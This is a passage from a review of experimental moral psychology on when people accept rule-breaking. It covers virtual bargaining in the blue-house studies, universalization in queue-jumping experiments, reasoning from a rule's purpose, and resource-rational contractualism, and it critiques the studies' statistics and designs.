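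A also has the larger total, so players who maximised the total would make the same choice. The two theories predict different choices when the possible outcomes are (10, 1) and (5, 5). The first has the larger total, 11 against 10, but the second has the larger product, 25 against 10. Misyak and Chater expect players to choose (5, 5), though this is an intuition, not an experimental result. They also point out that players who trusted each other to share the winnings afterwards would choose the larger total.

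Their experiment added a move to the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinarily, players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 40 and leaves the other with 10. Defecting always earns more, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The new move, a boobytrap, works like cooperation except that it lowers the player's own score by 1 and gives anyone who defects against it −100. Because plain cooperation always earns slightly more than the trap, standard theory predicts that nobody will set one and that everyone will still defect. Negotiators could do better by agreeing to set traps, since each would get 29 and neither could exploit the other.

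Among 18 students, defection fell from 92.5% of choices in the ordinary dilemma to 8.9% in the full game with traps, where 21.7% of choices were traps. The result fits virtual bargaining much better than it fits the Nash equilibrium. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that random mistakes could also explain it, because a player who fears an accidental trap has good reason not to defect.

### Hank and the mysterious stranger

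*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses virtual bargaining to predict what people think is permissible. In its main story, a wealthy stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The rule that only owners may alter their property forbids this. But the rule was not made with such offers in mind, and the neighbour might be delighted if Hank shared the money. Levine and colleagues chose such odd cases so that participants could not rely on a verdict they already knew.

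They compare several models of how people might judge Hank.

- In the agreement model, Hank may accept if the offer is large enough for him to pay what the neighbour would demand.
- A strict rule forbids every case. A more lenient one treats greater damage as a worse violation but ignores the offer.
- A welfare-maximizing judge approves if the money is worth more than the damage, whoever ends up with it. A more sophisticated version recognises that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so an even split between equally wealthy neighbours does the most good.
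- In the preference model, Hank may do what he prefers, but he cares somewhat about his neighbour, so damage to the neighbour's property makes him worse off too.

| Model | Effect of a larger offer | Effect of greater damage | Payment to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | more acceptable | less acceptable | compensation or half the offer; all of it if the damage is greater |
| Strict rule | none | none | no prediction |
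| Lenient rule | none | less acceptable | no prediction |
| Welfare, simple | more acceptable | less acceptable | any amount |
| Welfare, sophisticated | more acceptable | less acceptable | about half the offer |
| Preference | more acceptable | less acceptable | compensation; all of the offer if the damage is greater |

Judgments of acceptability can therefore count against the rule models but can't distinguish between the other four. If the offer exceeds the damage, Hank can pay his neighbour enough to leave them both better off, so the choice they would agree to is also the one with the higher total welfare. Misyak and Chater make the same point about players who can share their winnings.

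### When people let Hank accept

In the first study, 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each group of 60 read about either one of five offers ($100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million) or a threat to the life of Hank's son. Another 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept for each kind of damage.

These compensation demands varied widely. An owner whose grandfather carved the mailbox, for example, would want far more than one who had never liked its colour. Levine and colleagues use the 90th percentile, an amount that would satisfy nine owners out of ten, because they assume that people who know nothing about the neighbour are cautious.

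An earlier conference paper, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, states the model as a logistic function:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (offer − β × compensation)))

Here γ controls how sharply approval changes, and β allows for harms beyond the damage itself, such as a strained friendship. If compensation is $5,000 and β is 2, approval reaches 50% at an offer of $10,000. The 2024 analysis uses the logarithms of the two amounts, so going from $100 to $1,000 counts as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million.

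Approval rose with the offer (a coefficient of 0.136) and fell with the compensation demanded (−0.212). If the logarithms are natural, raising the offer from $100 to $1 million multiplies the odds of approval by about 3.5, enough to raise approval from 20% to 47%. Approval rarely passed 50% for any sum of money, but the vast majority approved when the son's life was at stake.

Despite the group trends, many participants were rule absolutists, people who judge every breach of a rule impermissible. Levine and colleagues report that 59.7% of participants rejected all ten cases, leaving 123 who accepted at least one. (These figures imply a total of about 305, not 360, so they probably exclude the group that read about the threat.) Both trends remained significant among the 123.

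The true share of absolutists may well be lower, because each person saw only one offer. Someone who read about $100 and rejected everything may have reasoned that $100 would not pay for repainting a house, let alone rebuilding one. If so, that person was thinking about compensation and would have approved of some cases at $1 million. The coefficients support this suspicion, since the coefficient for the offer drops from 0.136 to 0.073 without the people who rejected everything, as expected if small offers led some of them to refuse. A study that showed each person several offers would give a better count. Stakes may matter too. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether higher stakes make people bargain instead of following the rule.

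### What Hank owes, and to whom

Participants also said how much Hank should give his neighbour if he accepted the offer. For every offer and every kind of damage, a substantial share chose an even split. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many said he should give the whole offer. Levine and colleagues then excluded payments between 50% and 55% of the offer. For offers of $10,000 or more, the remaining payments rose with the compensation that owners would demand. For offers of $100 and $1,000, they did not, because most demands exceeded the offer.

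None of the rival models predicts this whole pattern, but a mixture could. Some people might want Hank to pay for the damage because he cares about his neighbour, and others might split the money to maximise welfare. The second study tested this possibility. In it, Hank must pick a house at random from the phone book, and it belongs to Steve, a stranger he has no time to contact. Hank has also read in the newspaper about Carol, whose house painters had painted by mistake. Participants who wanted to maximise welfare should tell Hank to give the money to charity, while those who wanted him to act on a general concern for others should see as much reason for him to pay Carol as Steve.

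Of the 163 participants, 86 wanted Hank to pay Steve, and 17 of those 86 also wanted him to pay Carol. Only three (1.8%) chose charity, while 68 (41.7%) thought he should turn the stranger away.

This is strong evidence against both rivals, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that people who damage someone's property owe the owner restitution. Hank painted Steve's house and had nothing to do with Carol's, so he owes Steve, and people can see that without imagining a negotiation. Levine and colleagues note that one theory of anger makes the same prediction, since Steve would be angry with Hank and Carol would not. Restitution could also explain many of the payments in the first study, because participants who thought Hank should have refused still had to say what he owed "given what he did".

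Equal splits are harder to explain as restitution. In one version of the story in the conference paper, someone else's mix-up turns the neighbour's house blue, and a stranger happens to give Hank $1 million unconditionally. About as many participants as in the original story wanted Hank to give the neighbour something, but the vast majority chose a small amount, enough to repaint the house, and almost nobody chose half. People therefore seem to split the money equally only when the neighbour's house helped to earn it. Payments that merely cover the damage are poor evidence of bargaining, because people also suggest them when there is nothing to bargain over.

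### A neighbour who would refuse

If people imagine an agreement, their judgments should depend on whom they imagine agreeing. In another pair of studies, the neighbour is away on holiday and Hank can't reach him before the stranger leaves. Some participants read that the neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable, incredibly protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he thought he would gain.

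In the first study, which had 145 participants after exclusions, people chose to accept and share the money more often when the neighbour was reasonable, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). Levine and colleagues repeated the study with 582 people and found a clear difference (p < 0.0001). If the groups were equal in size, the test statistics imply a gap of roughly 15 percentage points in the first study and 30 in the second, so the second result was clearer because the effect was larger as well as the sample.

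The result supports imagined consent more than imagined bargaining, because participants read what the neighbour would say and did not have to work it out. Harm could also explain why judgements differed between the two descriptions. A man who is incredibly protective of his house would presumably suffer more from finding it blue, so a judge who cared only about harm would be stricter in his case too.

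Contractualists disagree about whether an unreasonable refusal *should* count. In the philosopher David Gauthier's version, people bargain from their own preferences, so the neighbour's refusal blocks the deal. For Scanlon, an act is wrong only if someone could reasonably reject the policy behind it, and stubbornness is not a reasonable ground. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that resource-rational contractualism, the broader theory that Levine and colleagues are developing, blurs the distinction between these two views. They argue that strategic self-interest can't explain moral judgments between unequal parties without standards of fairness and justification.

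In the house case, Gauthier's version seems closer to ordinary morality. Owners don't have to give good reasons for keeping their house's colour. But suppose the same neighbour would refuse to have his mailbox painted even to save the life of Hank's son. Under a model that used his real preferences, it would be wrong for Hank to touch the mailbox, and hardly anyone would accept that. Levine and colleagues did not test a case with both the unreasonable neighbour and the threat. Such a case would show whether people stop counting a refusal once it becomes outrageous.

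### Imagined consent when Hank could ask

People usually rely on imagined consent when they can't get actual consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the patient would surely agree, but she must ask if the patient is awake. Steve and the neighbour on holiday can't be reached. In the first study's story, however, Hank could ask his neighbour. Some of the people who rejected every case may have objected to his not asking rather than to the painting. Adding a sentence saying that the neighbour couldn't be reached would test this.

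Levine and colleagues suggest a related test for people who always refuse, which is to tell them that the neighbour is out of town but would be happy with suitable compensation. Those who believe that nobody may alter someone's property without prior consent should still refuse, while those who had imagined an outraged neighbour should change their minds.

Philosophers have a more general objection, which is that hypothetical consent doesn't justify anything by itself. If the neighbour would agree because he would be half a million dollars richer, then the money justifies painting his house, and his imagined "yes" adds nothing. One reply is that two people who would gain equally may still answer differently, and that it matters which of them owns the house. The studies with the unreasonable neighbour can't show that this reply is right. They do suggest that participants agree with it, although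 participants may instead have thought that the protective owner would lose more.

People may also think that Hank should accept the offer without thinking that imagined consent makes accepting ethical. The conference paper reports the free-text answers of 24 people to the version with the absent neighbour. Of these, 74% said that Hank should accept, and most of them mentioned paying the neighbour before anyone had suggested it. Yet only 43% said there was an ethical way for him to accept. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". At least for this person, the neighbour's likely agreement made breaking the rule sensible but not permissible. Some participants did justify accepting by describing a later conversation with the neighbour, but all participants were also told to imagine one, so most of the answers are weak evidence of what people do unprompted.

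### Whether people simulate a bargain

The Nash bargaining solution makes a precise prediction about the payment. Suppose the neighbour would accept $10,000 to have his house painted. If Hank pays him an amount *s* out of the $1 million, Hank gains 1,000,000 − s and the neighbour gains s − 10,000. The product of these gains is largest when

s = (1,000,000 + 10,000) / 2 = 505,000

Each then gains $495,000. An even split comes very close to this. Compensating the neighbour only for his loss is the worst deal he would accept. It leaves him exactly as well off as before, so the product is zero.

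Levine and colleagues accommodate both kinds of payment by allowing several possible agreements, depending on how much bargaining power people give the neighbour. This is plausible, since he could veto the deal if Hank had to ask him. But without an independent measure of that power, the theory can fit almost any payment between the cost of the damage and the whole offer. A smaller offer would give a better test. If the stranger offers $10,000 and the neighbour would accept $4,000, restitution gives him $4,000, an even split of the offer gives him $5,000, and the Nash solution gives him $7,000. The reported analysis does not test for payments that match the Nash solution.

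Cases with no damage to compensate provide better evidence that people think about bargaining. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, by Le Pargneux and Cushman, reports five experiments with 3,025 people in total. In one scenario, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he has less to lose if they fail to agree.

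Suppose the ring is worth 10 to Frank, the watch is worth 3 to Sam, and whoever climbs down loses 2. Total welfare is 11 whoever goes, so maximizing it doesn't determine who should go. The product of their gains is 8 × 3 = 24 if Frank goes and 10 × 1 = 10 if Sam goes, so under the bargain Frank goes. Participants' judgments followed the same pattern across the scenarios. They thought it less appropriate for the weaker party than for the stronger party to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it.

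The size of the imbalance made no detectable difference, though Le Pargneux and Cushman had expected people to be more lenient towards the weaker party when the imbalance was smaller. If the watch were worth 8, the products would be 64 and 60, and someone who calculated them should find it nearly as acceptable to send Sam. The results better fit a simpler rule, that whoever needs the outcome more should do the dirty work. People could have learned this rule from past negotiations and could apply it without simulating a new negotiation.

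People also don't always approve of what bargainers would agree to. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios, each with a solution that bargaining theory recommends. Over 80% considered the solution immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that bargaining power affects judgments of fairness only when the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports that people across diverse cultures think it fair to favour the party with more bargaining power in a negotiation, but favour the disadvantaged party in other situations. The even splits in Hank's case may therefore depend on participants seeing the neighbour as a partner in a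 deal, and the theory does not yet predict when they will.

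## Jumping the queue: when people accept rule-breaking

The blue-house studies used an offer so unusual that nobody had a ready judgment about it. By contrast, everyone knows the rule against cutting in line, as well as cases in which it doesn't seem to apply. Queues also allow a harder test of universalization. In the fishing studies, Levine and colleagues told participants how many hooks would empty the lake, but someone who watches a stranger leave a queue has to work out for themselves what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

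### Eight figures queuing for water

Kwon and colleagues built a simple video game in which eight figures fetch water from wells, ponds or streams and carry it back to their buckets. A figure moves one square at a time, takes three time steps to collect water, and can't enter a square that another figure occupies. All eight start in a line, and then one leaves it and heads straight for the water. The 39 maps differ in how many water sources there are, how far apart they are, and how many figures fit through the gaps between rocks and trees. On some maps everyone could leave the line without trouble, while on others they would jam a narrow path.

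To predict what would happen if everyone felt free to leave, the model lets all eight figures plan selfishly. At every time step, each figure finds the shortest path to its next goal, treating the others as obstacles that won't move. It then chooses a move by a softmax rule:

P(move) = e^(−C/T) / Σ e^(−C′/T)

C is the length of the shortest path that begins with that move, the sum runs over all available moves, and T sets the amount of noise. If one move leads to a path of 10 steps and the only other to a path of 11, a figure with T = 1 takes the shorter path 73% of the time. Kwon and colleagues set T to 0.0001, so a figure practically never takes the longer path, and the noise only breaks ties between equally short ones. Without noise, the figures sometimes blocked each other permanently. The figures move in the order of the original line, so that no two enter the same square at once. The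 model averages five runs per map.

The model then compares the figures' finishing times with those they would have had if everyone had stayed in line. Suppose three figures would finish after 20, 30 and 40 steps if they all stayed in line. If the last one cuts ahead of the middle one, it finishes after 24 steps instead of 40, the middle one finishes after 34 instead of 30, and the first still finishes after 20. If all three left the line, they would get in each other's way and finish after 30, 40 and 50 steps.

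| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate welfare | total time saved | (90 − 78) / 40 = 0.3 |
| Ordinal harm | places lost by figures using the same water source | 1 |
| Cardinal harm | time lost by those who finish later | 4 / 40 = 0.1 |
| Inequality | change in the gap between the first and last to finish | (14 − 20) / 40 = −0.15 |
| Universalizability | total time saved if everyone leaves | (90 − 120) / 40 = −0.75 |

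Dividing by 40, the time the last figure would have needed in line, makes large and small maps comparable. The cutter in this example saves time overall and makes the finishing times more equal, but things would go badly if everyone did it. In one of the real maps, which is much like this example, the figure that leaves the line sneaks into a narrow path. This raises total welfare and equality and does only slight harm, but participants judged it to be wrong.

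### How well the model fits

One group of 49 people rated how morally acceptable each departure was, from −50 to 50. A separate group of 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt at liberty to leave the line. (Ten people who judged acceptability and seven who judged universalizability failed control questions. The paper's percentages work out only for the remaining 39 and 43.)

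The average answers about everyone leaving correlated at 0.84 with the simulation, so people can roughly foresee the jams. But they seem to take a shortcut. A few maps have identical layouts but show one figure's departure turning out differently, and people's answers about everyone leaving changed with what they had just seen.

A weighted sum of the five measures had a correlation of 0.891 with the average moral judgments. Kwon and colleagues then removed one measure at a time.

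| Measure removed | Correlation | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 314.3 |
| Universalizability | 0.839 | 326.2 |
| Aggregate welfare | 0.854 | 322.7 |
| Ordinal harm | 0.830 | 328.1 |
| Cardinal harm | 0.877 | 316.5 |
| Inequality | 0.872 | 318.0 |

Universalizability clearly improves the model's fit to people's judgments. Ordinal harm improves it slightly more, so people seem to care at least as much about whether anyone loses their place as about what would happen if everyone jumped the queue.

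The paper's text calls all five measures significant, but its table doesn't mark cardinal harm as such. The coefficient for cardinal harm also has a surprising sign. It is about +33, as if delaying other people made leaving the line more acceptable. The explanation is probably arithmetic. Aggregate welfare is the time that some figures save minus the time that others lose, and the time that others lose *is* cardinal harm. Since the coefficient for welfare is about 42, the model adds

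42 × (saved − lost) + 33 × lost = 42 × saved − 9 × lost

Lost time therefore still counts against the figure that leaves, but much less than saved time counts in its favour. Inequality also has a positive coefficient, perhaps because a figure that finds a free well and finishes first widens the gap without slowing anyone down.

Kwon and colleagues also varied how the model evaluates the imagined world in which everyone leaves. Measuring the cardinal harm in that world fitted almost as well as measuring total welfare, with an AIC of 315.8 against 314.3. The results therefore don't show whether people ask if the group as a whole would be worse off or if particular people would be harmed. The fishing studies left much the same question open.

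### Who universalizes, and who always says no

In separate fits to each participant's ratings, universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of people, ordinal harm for 59%, aggregate welfare for 51%, cardinal harm for 31% and inequality for 26%. In the fishing study, only 27% of people changed their judgment with the number of people interested in the hook. The 64% and 27% are hard to compare, because participants in the fishing study were counted only if they switched from yes to no, while participants in the queue study could show small shifts on a 100-point scale.

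A significant coefficient shows that someone's ratings follow the simulated jams, but not that the person imagined them. Someone who simply disapproved of pushing into narrow spaces would give similar ratings. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the simulation with a model that uses only visible features, such as the number of entrances, as Kleiman-Weiner did for the trolley cases. Simulating eight planners in one's head is also hard. A follow-up, *How do People Universalize?*, compares people's judgments with versions of the simulation that require more or less computation, varying how thoroughly the figures plan and how far they anticipate each other's plans.

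None of the participants in the queue study was a rule absolutist, whereas about 60% of people in the first blue-house study rejected every case they saw. The queue study used a looser standard for permission. It counted any rating of 0 or above, so one neutral answer in 39 was enough to keep a participant from being classed as an absolutist. Participants also read that people "can leave the line", with no mention of a rule against it. On a map with a wide-open lake, some may not have thought there was any rule to break.

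### Reasons for cutting at a deli, a bathroom and an airport

The figures in the game have no reason to leave the line except to be faster, but real people who cut usually offer a better reason. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, researchers wrote 25 such reasons, 12 set at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another. In another, someone arrives to clean the bathroom. The researchers analysed answers from 301 people, who each read about one place.

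The researchers recorded whether each person cutting in line wanted the main service that the line provides. This could explain why asking for a refill of tap water seems fine and buying another soda does not, even if both take the cashier equally long. Participants also rated how the cutting would affect the first, middle and last person in line, the cutter, and everyone combined. They then rated how people would fare if everyone "in this situation" cut in line. Of these ratings, the last correlated most strongly with whether participants accepted the cutting.

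In the water study, Kwon and colleagues asked about everyone leaving the line, whatever their reason. The deli question is about everyone who has dropped a spoon, so it tests a narrower principle that already includes the excuse.

Whether participants gave these ratings before or after their verdicts made no detectable difference. The researchers suspect that people make such evaluations to reach a verdict even when not asked to. The result is equally consistent with people reaching a verdict in some other way and then adjusting their ratings to match.

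To represent the judgments, the researchers extended the CP-net, a computer science tool that represents conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". Their version, the SEP-net, has three layers. Scenario variables describe the context, such as the place and the reason for cutting. Evaluation variables are a person's estimates about the scenario, such as how much worse off the last person in line will be. The preference variable is the verdict. Arrows can run from the scenario through the evaluations to the verdict, which represents deliberation, or straight from the scenario to the verdict, which represents a rule applied without looking at the details.

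Unlike a weighted sum, the layered model lets the same fact affect a judgment both directly and through people's evaluations. Judgments at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, although the place had little effect on most of the evaluations. The researchers therefore added a direct link from place to judgment, as if people held a stricter or looser rule for airports. But the airport scenarios also used different reasons for cutting, such as a crying baby or a flight that leaves in 20 minutes, so the reasons may explain the difference.

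The network is an incomplete model of the data. It gives one preferred verdict for each case, so it can't reproduce graded approval unless different people have different networks. It leaves out whether the person had already waited, although the researchers recorded this. It also leaves out the cutter's own benefit, because they found no effect of it on the verdicts. That finding is hard to reconcile with a larger set of queue cases in *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022). There, 88% of people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip ahead. The 2024 journal version of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* reports that the preference model predicted participants' judgments better than standard machine-learning methods did.

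### What a queue is for

Whether someone wants the main service matters because the function of a queue is to serve those who wait. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, state this function as "if you pay the cost, you get the reward". They tested it with stories about children lining up for a snack, and combined it with a condition under which people in a queue would agree to let urgent cases go first.

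Letting someone in costs a person time today but may pay off later, when that person is the one in a hurry. According to a result from queueing theory, selfish people can sustain such an arrangement if

δ / (1 − δ) ≥ c / (C − c) × 1 / (α × (1 − α))

Here c is the cost of waiting for an ordinary person, C the cost for someone in a hurry, α the share of people in a hurry, and δ how much the next occasion counts relative to this one. If C is five times c and half of all people are in a hurry, the right side is ¼ × 4 = 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. If only one person in ten is in a hurry, δ must be at least 0.74, because those who give way seldom need the favour returned. The minimum is also 0.74 if nine in ten are in a hurry, because people would have to give way all the time.

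In their first study, with 48 people, White and colleagues predicted verdicts from the agreement condition (participants' estimates of cost and frequency) and the function of the line (whether the cutter would get a snack). A model with only the agreement condition had a BIC of 0.9, one with only the function had −12.5, and one with both had −21.2. Lower is better, so the function of the line accounted for verdicts better than the agreement condition did, and the two together did better than either alone.

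The second study, with 200 people, varied how long a child had already waited and how much the child had received. In one story, a boy has waited his full turn, but half the cookies in his bag are crushed. He has done all the waiting for half the cookies, so letting him go to the front serves the function of the line. Letting a girl who already has her snack go to the front for a napkin doesn't threaten that function either. Including the difference between reward and waiting improved the BIC from −1.4 to −16.0, so people seem to consider how far the line has already served its function for someone, not only whether the person is cutting. The models' correlations with average judgments were above 0.9, but White and colleagues calculated them on the same stories they had used to fit the models, and they note that individuals differed greatly.

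The boy with the crushed cookies would break the simple rule and still serve its function. A person can also follow the rule without serving its function. Someone who joins the back of the line and then orders for thirty friends has not cut in front of anyone, but the people behind him are unlikely to feel that he has waited his turn.

### A rule invented for the occasion

People have had years to learn when cutting in line is acceptable, so testing whether they can also work out exceptions for themselves requires a rule they haven't met before. Jin and colleagues used stories about a summer camp that bans cannonballing (jumping into the pool curled up in a ball). In some stories, the splashes would ruin the children's art beside the pool. In others, the noise would distract the children who are making it. In 14 of the 28 scenarios, most of the 149 participants accepted the jump.

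One girl is so small that her cannonballs make a big splash but no loud noise. When the rule was meant to protect the art, only 32% of participants let her jump. When it was meant to prevent noise, someone who reasons from the rule's purpose should let her jump, because she would not defeat that purpose. Someone who knows only the words "no cannonballing" has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

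In other scenarios, the ban serves no purpose that day, either because there is no art class or because the children in the art tent are already making plenty of noise popping paint balloons. In others, the ban still serves its purpose, but there is a competing reason to break it. For example, a bee is attacking a girl, and she needs to get into the water quickly. Her jump will distract the children, which the rule is meant to prevent, yet 70% of participants allowed it.

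Jin and colleagues describe the reasoning in three steps: work out what the rule is for, check whether the act would defeat that purpose, and consider what else people stand to gain or lose. The first two steps explain why a jump is harmless when there is no art class, while the bee matters only at the third. A model that only compared costs and benefits could also handle all these cases, since ruined paintings are a cost. In that model, the rule's purpose would only help identify which costs to look for.

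### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Lawyers have argued about such cases for decades. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the wording of a rule banning vehicles from a park is enough to settle at least some cases. For example, a car is a vehicle, so it may not enter. Lon Fuller replied that nobody can understand a rule without asking what it is for. He gave the example of a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but as a memorial it would pose no danger of running anyone over.

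Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida studied this dispute experimentally, testing whether ordinary people use a rule's text or its purpose to decide if someone has broken it. Both influenced the answers, but the text mattered more. Purpose had an effect when people judged spontaneously, and they kept closer to the text when the conditions favoured analysis.

This conflicts with the SEP-net, in which people apply a simple rule quickly and need deliberation to consider its purpose. The conflict may arise because the queue studies asked participants whether an act was acceptable, while the vehicle experiments asked whether it broke the rule. Careful thought will draw people's attention to the word "vehicle" if they are deciding whether a memorial truck on a pedestal is one, but away from the word if they are deciding whether the memorial does any harm.

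People answer the two questions differently. In another set of experiments, adults did not consider people morally blameworthy for acts that went against the letter of a law but not its spirit. But they said those same acts violated the law, and that acts against only its spirit complied with the law.

Loopholes, which the psychologist Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues study, respect the letter of a rule but not its purpose. For example, a child who has to be in bed by eight gets into bed at eight with a torch and a comic. The child understands the rule's purpose, because otherwise there would be no reason to choose this way around it. A model that judges only by wording would classify this as acceptable, while one that judges only by purpose would classify it as plain disobedience. A model has to represent both wording and purpose to explain why people often find a loophole cheeky rather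 than defiant.

### Whether the exception is part of the rule

People who let the diabetic customer order first may think that she breaks the rule against cutting but that her need outweighs it. Or they may think the rule was always "don't cut unless you urgently need to", in which case she breaks no rule. Kwon and colleagues leave this open, writing that their participants saw either exceptions or "fine-grained application conditions" in the rule.

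People's verdicts on queue-jumping aren't enough to show whether they weigh reasons or follow a rule with exceptions. Any procedure for weighing reasons can be rewritten as a rule with a very long "unless" clause that lists every case where the weighing favours cutting, and the two would then give the same verdict in every case.

Researchers could ask separately whether the act is acceptable and whether it breaks the rule. In the experiments on the letter and spirit of the law, participants answered both questions and said that some blameless acts broke the law. This is evidence for overriding, at least for laws, which have an official text. The rule about queues has no such text, and "no cutting" may be only a rough summary of what people believe. Nobody asked the people who judged the water game whether the figure had broken a rule.

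Another test is what the person owes afterwards. If the rule still has some force, the diabetic customer should apologise or explain herself to the people she passes. The man who needs a new spoon owes them much less, because he has already waited. In one of the blue-house studies, about half of the participants thought that Hank should pay the owner of the house he had painted, which is weak evidence that the rule kept some force. A defender of the finer rule can answer that payment is part of the rule, which lets people alter a neighbour's property only if they compensate the neighbour. An apology is harder to explain this way, because people don't normally apologise for doing what the rules allow.

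The pool rule provides a different kind of evidence because participants had only just heard of it and could not have memorised its exceptions. If they applied a finer rule, they must have constructed it while reading. This is plausible for the day without an art class, because the rule's stated purpose implies that the ban is pointless then. It is less plausible for the bee, which has nothing to do with art or noise. People may attach a general clause, "unless it is an emergency", to almost every rule. But they would still have to decide whether an emergency is serious enough to justify this much noise, and that is hard to distinguish from weighing. The most natural reading is that some exceptions follow from a rule's purpose, while others come from interests that compete with it.

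A sharper experiment would vary the need and the delay together for the same person. Someone who follows the clause "unless you are ill" should let a sick customer through whether it takes one minute or ten, while someone who weighs need against delay should demand a greater need as the delay grows. Group averages can't distinguish the two, because people with different fixed clauses would together also produce a gradual curve. The individual fits in the water study come closest to this test. The percentages for the five measures add up to 231, so a typical participant's ratings depended on more than two of them. That fits weighing better than a single clause, though participants rated acceptability on a scale rather than answering yes or no.

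## Raising the stakes: choosing between quick and costly ways of judging

People judging a queue-jumper may apply the rule against cutting, estimate who will lose time, or imagine everyone leaving the line. The models described so far each capture one or two of these methods, but they don't predict which one a person will use on a given occasion. Resource-rational contractualism (RRC) is an attempt to predict this choice. On this theory, all the methods approximate the same ideal, the agreement the affected people would reach if they could negotiate. The methods differ in accuracy and effort, so people who use limited time well should use quick methods for small matters and more effortful ones for important matters.

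Levine and colleagues published the theory online in October 2024 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles together with responses from other researchers. The 27 commentaries appeared on 25 June 2026. Levine and colleagues call RRC a "triple theory", after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who tried to reconcile the three families of moral philosophy. As Le Pargneux explains, Parfit thought an act was wrong if it broke principles that would make things go best, that everyone could will to be universal laws, and that nobody could reasonably reject. RRC makes a claim about psychology instead, and its proponents don't expect it to cover every moral judgment.

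### Two ways to save effort

Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate what to do in each case, but hardly anyone can do that for every small decision. People can save effort by predicting what everyone would agree to, or by agreeing on a general standard and reusing it across cases.

Some standards set how much each person's welfare counts. People rarely negotiate these standards openly, but Levine and colleagues think they negotiate them through emotions. An employee who gets annoyed when his boss ignores his birthday after celebrating a colleague's is, in effect, asking for his welfare to count for more.

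Other standards are rules about actions, such as a ban on parking after 8pm. A rule has to be general enough to be useful and specific enough to be accurate. A ban on doing anything at all covers every situation but is often wrong. A ban on stealing from one particular woman in one café on 7 May is always right, but it saves no effort because it applies only once.

### Simulating an outcome or using a stored value

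Levine and colleagues sort the ways of predicting an agreement with the distinction that Cushman illustrates with chess. Planning, which simulates outcomes, is model-based evaluation. Relying on a tally, a value stored from experience, is model-free evaluation. The simplest way to update a stored value is

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

where α sets how much each experience counts. Suppose shoving starts at 0 for a child, α is 0.5, and every shove leads to tears and a scolding, worth −10. After three shoves the stored value has gone from 0 to −5, −7.5 and −8.75. Then a bicycle is about to hit a friend. Planning shows that a shove would cost a bruise, worth −10, but prevent an injury worth −50. The stored value is still −8.75, because it summarises past shoves and contains nothing about bicycles.

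In RRC, a method is model-based if people imagine how the negotiation would go, and model-free if they reuse an earlier agreement. Adding up welfare is model-based in Cushman's sense because it requires predicting outcomes, but it is model-free in RRC if the weights come from earlier agreements. The table gives an example of each method.

| What people agree on | Actual negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Reuse of an earlier agreement |
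|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Two colleagues discuss who gets an empty office | Virtual bargaining: would a colleague let me take her granola bar if I could ask? | Precedent: the professor ignored my lateness on the first day, so a penalty on the second is unfair |
| A welfare standard | A health agency debates how to share limited resources | Implied valuation: would my friend conclude that I care too little about her? | Weighted welfare: the children's wishes count equally, so cut the cake to please them equally |
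| An action standard | Fishermen agree on limits for their fishery | Universalization: what if everyone felt free to do this? | Rule-following: this pool probably has the same rules as the last one |

People can also combine the methods. For example, an imagined negotiation may produce a rule that they then apply without further thought. In *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, Radkani and Saxe add that people can save effort by leaving the negotiation to a legitimate representative, as union members do.

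People should also be able to infer the interests behind an agreement, much as inverse planning infers a goal from an action. Levine and colleagues imagine a village where anyone may take unlimited water from a nearby well. Most people may take only one bucket a week from a distant well, but those who are pregnant or sick may take one a day. A traveller there can infer that the distant well's water is scarce and valuable, and perhaps cleaner. Someone who understands a rule in this way should be better at finding acceptable exceptions to it, though Levine and colleagues leave much of this for future experiments.

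### Why the ideal is an agreement

Psychologists had already proposed that moral rules are low-effort approximations to maximising welfare. Levine and colleagues replace welfare with agreement because many ordinary rules seem to protect individuals even when breaking them would do more good. A promise binds the person who made it until the other party releases them, even if breaking it would help someone more than it hurts the other party. Property works similarly. Most people think a rich baker may charge a poor customer for bread, even though giving it away might increase total welfare.

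These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a rule can maximise welfare overall without doing so in each case. If people could break promises whenever it did slightly more good, nobody could rely on promises, and everyone might be worse off. Someone who wanted to maximise welfare could therefore also favour a strict rule against breaking promises.

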